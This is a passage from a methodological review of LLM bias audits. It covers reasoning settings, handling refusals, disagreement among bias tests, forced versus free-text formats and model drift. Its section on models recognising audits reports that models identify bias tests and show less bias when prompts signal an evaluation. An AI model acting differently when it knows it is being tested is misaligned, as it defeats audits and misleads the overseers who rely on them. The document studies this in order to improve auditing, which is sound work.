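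Apsel and Jones had expected lower scores because of a theory that implicit associations come from statistical learning, or picking up on what tends to occur together. Earlier research had found that reasoning makes models worse at some statistical learning tasks, such as judging whether a string of letters follows an unstated grammar. But if reasoning weakened learned associations in general, it should also weaken those that have nothing to do with social groups.

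The second experiment used words such as "cause" and "restore", which people rate as neutral even though "cause" usually appears near bad things and "restore" near good ones. With reasoning off, the models tended to pair words like "cause" with negative words and words like "restore" with positive ones. Turning reasoning on did not significantly change this, though the GPT and Claude scores rose slightly.

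The result counts against the idea that reasoning simply suppresses statistical associations. Apsel and Jones think reasoning may instead bring in values that developers taught the models about social groups. However, they did not examine the models' written reasoning, and the second experiment used only eight neutral words. Its list of negative words also included "racism" and "bigotry", which have social content.

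For an interpretable test, a low score with reasoning on may mean that the model has learned to avoid a stereotype its training text contains. A researcher studying that text should therefore report the score with reasoning off. A predictive test should use the setting the model will be deployed with. Apsel and Jones didn't measure decisions, so their results don't show whether decision gaps shrink along with association scores.

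Auditors cannot always choose the same setting for every model. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, an audit of investment decisions, Facchini (2026) turned reasoning off for GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and set it to low effort for Claude Fable 5.1. Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash ran with their default reasoning, which users cannot turn off. Some of the differences between these models could therefore come from their settings.

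### Separating refusals from associations

A model may refuse to pair a group with a word, or answer in a form that the auditor's software cannot read. If the auditor counts these responses as errors, the score will mix unusable responses with wrong answers. Cohen and Kincaid (2026) separate the two in *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models*.

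Their test shows a model one word, such as "salary", and two pairings, such as "male + career" and "female + family". The model must choose the pairing that contains the word's category, here career. In the incongruent block, the pairings become "female + career" and "male + family". The analysis has two stages:

1. Estimate how often the model gives a valid answer.
2. Among valid answers only, subtract the share of correct answers in the incongruent block from the share in the congruent block.

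The second figure is associative interference. Suppose a model gets 78 of 80 words right in the congruent block. In the incongruent block it refuses 10 and gets 68 of the other 70 right. Counting refusals as errors gives 97.5% − 85.0% = 12.5 percentage points of interference. Leaving them out gives 97.5% − 97.1% = 0.4 points, so refusals account for nearly all of the apparent interference.

Cohen and Kincaid tested three models on 80 words per block:

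| Model | Interference, gender and career (points) | Interference, gender and science (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.6 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Both Claude figures and Gemini's 1.7 were distinguishable from zero. When the researchers shuffled the block labels as a check, the interference largely disappeared.

Refusals had little effect on these results. GPT-5, which had the most invalid answers, gave 75 valid answers out of 80 in every block, or 93.8%. The statistical model's estimates of GPT-5's valid-answer rate are higher, at about 98%, because they describe a typical word, and a few unusual words caused most of the failures. An auditor should report the raw rate alongside the estimate.

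Removing refusals can also hide bias. If a model refuses the items where it would have been most biased, the second stage never measures that bias. A predictive test also has to count refusals that could keep an applicant from getting an interview.

GPT-5's low interference does not show that it lacks the stereotype. People with strong associations usually sort the words correctly but more slowly, and this test measures errors, not speed. A model could sort "salary" correctly every time and still assign it to Ben when free to choose between Ben and Julia. Cohen and Kincaid likewise warn against treating a null result as proof of fairness.

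### Ten tests of ten models

An auditor who has chosen a reasoning setting and a rule for refusals must still choose among dozens of bias tests. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, examined whether that choice matters by giving ten tests of occupational gender bias to the same ten models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-4.7, MiMo V2.5, Kimi K2 and Mistral Large. They rebuilt each test from its published design, with 12 to 40 items per test.

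Two tests, BBQ and BiasAsker, were saturated, meaning that nearly all the models gave the same neutral answers. BBQ's questions can't be answered from the text provided, so the right answer is "unknown". In BiasAsker, models compare groups, and the median model answered "equal" 98% of the time, although Gemini 3 Flash did so only 45% of the time.

A saturated test shows that models have learned to answer direct questions neutrally, but not that they have no stereotypes. It also can't predict which model will have the larger decision gap, because its scores barely vary across models whose gaps differ. Developers still use such tests. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 includes BBQ. Such a test could still reveal that a new model had started giving stereotyped answers again.

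Saturation depends on the topic and the models. On questions about age, BBQ scores varied widely among the same ten models. Indirect tests may also still detect associations after direct tests no longer do. Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, used the LLM Word Association Test to study Straattaal, a Dutch street variety with words from Sranan, Papiamento and other languages. Models consistently linked it with people who have a migration background, and the link was stronger in larger and newer models. Straattaal developed among migrant communities, so the link may partly reflect knowledge and is not in itself evidence of prejudice.

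Results on the other eight tests ranged more widely. In the next table, a positive lean is stereotypical or favours men, and a negative one favours women. Reliability is the estimated agreement between model scores from different halves of a test's items, adjusted to the test's full length.

| Test | What the model does | Average lean | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked Personas | Writes descriptions of people | 0.57 | 0.39 |
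| WinoBias | Decides whom a pronoun refers to | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| OpinionQA | Answers an opinion survey about work | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Discrim-Eval | Makes yes-or-no decisions about people | 0.00 | Negative |
| BOLD | Continues a text, scored for positive or negative tone | −0.04 | Negative |
| Reference Letters | Writes letters of recommendation | −0.04 | Negative |
| Hiring probe | Picks one of two equal candidates | −0.37 | 0.56 |
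| BiasLab | Agrees or disagrees with mirrored statements | −0.38 | 0.11 |

Guey and colleagues overstate the evidence when they conclude that all eight tests detected bias on the grounds that each confidence interval excluded zero. They averaged the absolute values of the models' scores, and that average will be above zero even if the scores differ from zero only by chance. On Discrim-Eval, for example, GPT-5.2 scored 0.13 and Claude scored −0.09. The ten scores average 0.00, but their absolute values average 0.04.

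A better guide is whether the direction of the lean stays the same when the researchers resample the items. The direction stayed the same at least 95% of the time for five tests and 90% of the time for BOLD. For Reference Letters and Discrim-Eval, it stayed the same about half the time, as expected by chance. Five of the ten tests therefore provide strong evidence of gender bias.

### Detecting bias and ranking models

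To detect bias, a test only has to show that scores differ from zero in a consistent direction. Ranking is harder, because the test also has to separate one model from another. Guey and colleagues measured how well the tests agreed on a ranking with Kendall's W. If m tests rank n models, and S is the sum of squared differences between each model's total rank and the average total, then, without ties,

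W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

W is 1 when all the tests give the same ranking and 0 when every model has the same rank total. Suppose two tests rank three models 1, 2, 3 and a third ranks them 3, 2, 1. The totals are 5, 6 and 7, so S = 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 and W = 24/216 = 0.11. Random rankings produce an average W of 1/m, which is 0.125 for eight tests.

The eight tests had a W of 0.07. When the researchers shuffled the rankings 20,000 times, 83% of the shuffles agreed at least as well as the real rankings (p = 0.83). A company that chose the "least biased" model using one test could easily have chosen a different model using another test.

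The results are evidence against strong agreement between the tests, but the study could have missed weak agreement. It ranked only nine models, because Claude refused every item in the hiring probe, and W had to exceed 0.23 to be significant. Without ties, the average rank correlation between pairs of tests is (mW − 1)/(m − 1), where m is the number of tests. A W of 0.23 therefore corresponds to an average correlation of 0.12, and the observed W of 0.07 corresponds to −0.06.

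The results of unreliable tests would also differ even if the tests measured the same thing. BiasLab and OpinionQA have reliabilities of 0.11 and 0.04, so their expected correlation would be only about 0.07 even if the biases they measure were perfectly correlated.

To test whether the ten models were too alike to rank, Guey and colleagues added six weaker ones, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.2 3B. The reliability of Marked Personas rose from 0.39 to 0.71, BiasLab's from 0.11 to 0.22 and OpinionQA's from 0.04 to 0.13. But agreement between the tests' rankings did not improve. W was 0.13 for all sixteen models and 0.11 for the six weaker ones alone, both consistent with chance. The researchers take this as evidence that the tests measure different things.

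That explanation is plausible, but the control is weaker than it looks. The control on the weaker models did not include WinoBias or the hiring probe, the two most reliable tests. BiasLab and OpinionQA improved but were still unreliable, and Reference Letters and Discrim-Eval still had negative reliability. Tests this noisy might not have agreed even if they measured the same bias.

The main ranking also leaves out whether a model favours men or women. Direction isn't needed to identify the most biased model, but an auditor needs it to predict a decision gap. When Guey and colleagues kept the signs, W rose to 0.21, close to the threshold (p = 0.09).

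Their signed scores also allow a rough check of whether one test predicts another. Across nine models, WinoBias and the hiring probe correlate at 0.54, so models with more stereotyped pronoun choices tended to favour women less in hiring. That is below the 0.67 needed for significance with nine models, and it falls to 0.39 without Mistral Large. The relationship is worth testing on more models, but this result is not a basis for choosing a test.

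Longer tests would help with reliability. To raise it from r to a target t, an auditor has to multiply the number of items by

t(1 − r) / (r(1 − t))

Raising the hiring probe's reliability from 0.56 to 0.80 would take about 3.2 times as many items, or 38 instead of 12. Marked Personas would need about 250 items and BiasLab about 1,000. These figures are rough because the reliability estimates are very uncertain. Adding items would not make two tests agree if they measure different things.

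### Forced choices and free text

The hiring probe and BiasLab, which showed the clearest lean towards women, both require a model to commit to an answer. When models wrote freely about people or resolved pronouns, they leaned towards the stereotype. Qwen3-235B, for example, scored 0.56 on Marked Personas and −0.83 on the hiring probe. Both results can be correct, because a model may write stereotyped descriptions and still favour women when asked to choose.

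The contrast was even sharper for social class. In the hiring probe, models picked the working-class candidate over the one from an elite background in 273 of 278 decisions, although their descriptions of people still leaned slightly towards class stereotypes. The pattern did not hold for age. Models favoured younger candidates in the hiring probe, while BiasLab's results leaned against the age stereotype, so an auditor cannot assume that forced choices always favour the disadvantaged group.

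Forced choices can also make a model's bias look larger. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, compared the pronouns six open models chose with the probabilities the models gave each pronoun, and found that the choices tended to show more bias than the probabilities.

A researcher describing stereotypes in language should therefore report probabilities where available, or free text, which is closer to how people encounter a model's stereotypes. The hiring probe has the wrong format for the hospital, whose model assesses one applicant at a time.

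Some models refuse to choose. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to pick between men and women in every item of the hiring probe. It also gave no usable answer on age, but on class it refused only 8% of the time. Guey and colleagues recommend reporting "declined" as a separate outcome, because counting refusals as neutral would record a policy of refusing as zero bias. Dropping the model, as their ranking did, is also a problem, since declining to choose between people by their names is arguably the right response.

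### When a model recognises the audit

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether question format could reverse a model's racial bias. In an earlier benchmark on charitable aid, models had favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking applicants side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage by sending 40,726 requests to Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

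The applications were identical except for the name. Models rated each one from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected it, or ranked it among four. For each of these formats in each of three domains, the researchers planned to compare Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants separately with White applicants, and women with men, making 36 comparisons. About two would be significant by chance alone, so they corrected for the number of tests. After correction, none was significant, and the reversal did not appear.

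The evidence of equal treatment is strongest for hiring. Black applicants' shortlisting rate was 0.2 percentage points lower than White applicants', with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.2, which would easily pass an equivalence test with a margin of 1 percentage point. Their average rating was 0.047 points higher on the five-point scale. In lending, Black applicants' ratings were higher by a similar amount, 0.045 points, with an interval from 0.016 to 0.074. A small preference for them is therefore quite possible, even though the difference was not significant after correction.

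A null result is informative only if the study could have found an effect. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings and checked whether their analysis recovered them. A planted disparity of 0.50 produced an estimate of 0.48, and 0.25 produced 0.19. The intervals for 0.10 and 0.05 included zero, so the analysis could have missed a ranking penalty as small as the 0.067 positions reported in the aid study. Additional data ruled out a penalty of that size in hiring, but not in lending or triage. Planting disparities also tests only the analysis, not whether the models detected what the names signalled.

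The study's results on whether models recognize a bias test give reason for caution about the most common audit design. In the transparent version, a model was given the same application four times under names associated with different races. When asked afterwards what the request was for, models picked "a test of fairness or demographic bias" from a list every time, and gave that purpose in their own words 89% of the time. They also ranked all four applicants equally every time.

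These ties are not evidence of fairness, because the models also tied every set of applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. A tie is the obvious answer when the applications are otherwise identical and the instructions allow ties. A transparent ranking therefore provides almost no evidence of what a model would do with real applicants, who differ in many ways.

In the disguised version, the applications also differed in quality, and each race appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each position. When models then described the request in their own words, they called it a bias test only 2% of the time. When they picked a description from a list, they chose bias test 70% of the time, but they chose it 74% of the time for a placebo version with no racial comparison. The list evidently suggested the answer, so an auditor who wants to know whether a model recognised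 a test should ask an open question.

A model may answer differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026) examined models whose own values shaped their answers and found that adding a note that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias in almost all of them. That was not demographic bias, but Gao and Kreiss found a related effect with gender. Prompts that mentioned gender or looked like test instructions made models more likely to use "they" and less likely to use "he". Some of this effect may simply come from the change in wording, because asking for "the gendered pronoun" that comes to mind is a different question from asking for any word.

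An auditor can check for obvious clues before running a test. Alexander and colleagues had two researchers read each scenario without knowing whether it concerned race, gender identity or political ideology. If both guessed the topic correctly, the team reviewed the scenario again, and it excluded 26 after review. This check shows only what people notice, so it does not replace asking the model.

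Even a disguised audit can create differences of its own. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, the first applicant listed gained 0.11 positions on average, an effect at least comparable to any they found for race or gender. They had rotated the order, so this did not favour one group. One rewording of the instructions made practically no difference when tested on the same applications, but it had at first seemed to disadvantage Black applicants because the applications with Black names in the sample used happened to be weaker. Under the original wording, those applications averaged 2.96, against 3.39 for those with White names.

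### When the model changes

Even if an auditor controls all of these conditions, the developer can change the model. Facchini asked models whether to invest in a start-up and how much, varying only the founder's name and university. GPT-4.1 received the same prompts under the same model name in September 2025 and September 2026, and the overall pattern of its biases changed significantly. For example, its preference for founders with French names over those with White American names fell from 0.30 standard deviations to zero. When the analysis allowed for differences between individual names, no single change was significant after correction, so the evidence is stronger for a change in the overall pattern than for a change in any one bias.

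Some findings were more stable. Female founders received more money in all 16 runs, which included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The advantage ranged from 0.07 to 0.54 standard deviations. Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant gender gap in hiring, lending or triage with other recent models, which is another reason not to assume that a result from one task holds for another.

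Replacing a model can also change the form of a bias. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave founders from elite universities about €30,000 more than other founders when it chose to invest, but was only 7 percentage points more likely to fund them. For its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the difference in amounts fell to about €9,000 and the difference in funding rates rose to 33 points. An association test that accurately predicted the first model's investment amounts could therefore miss most of the second model's bias, unless the auditor rechecked its predictions against funding decisions.
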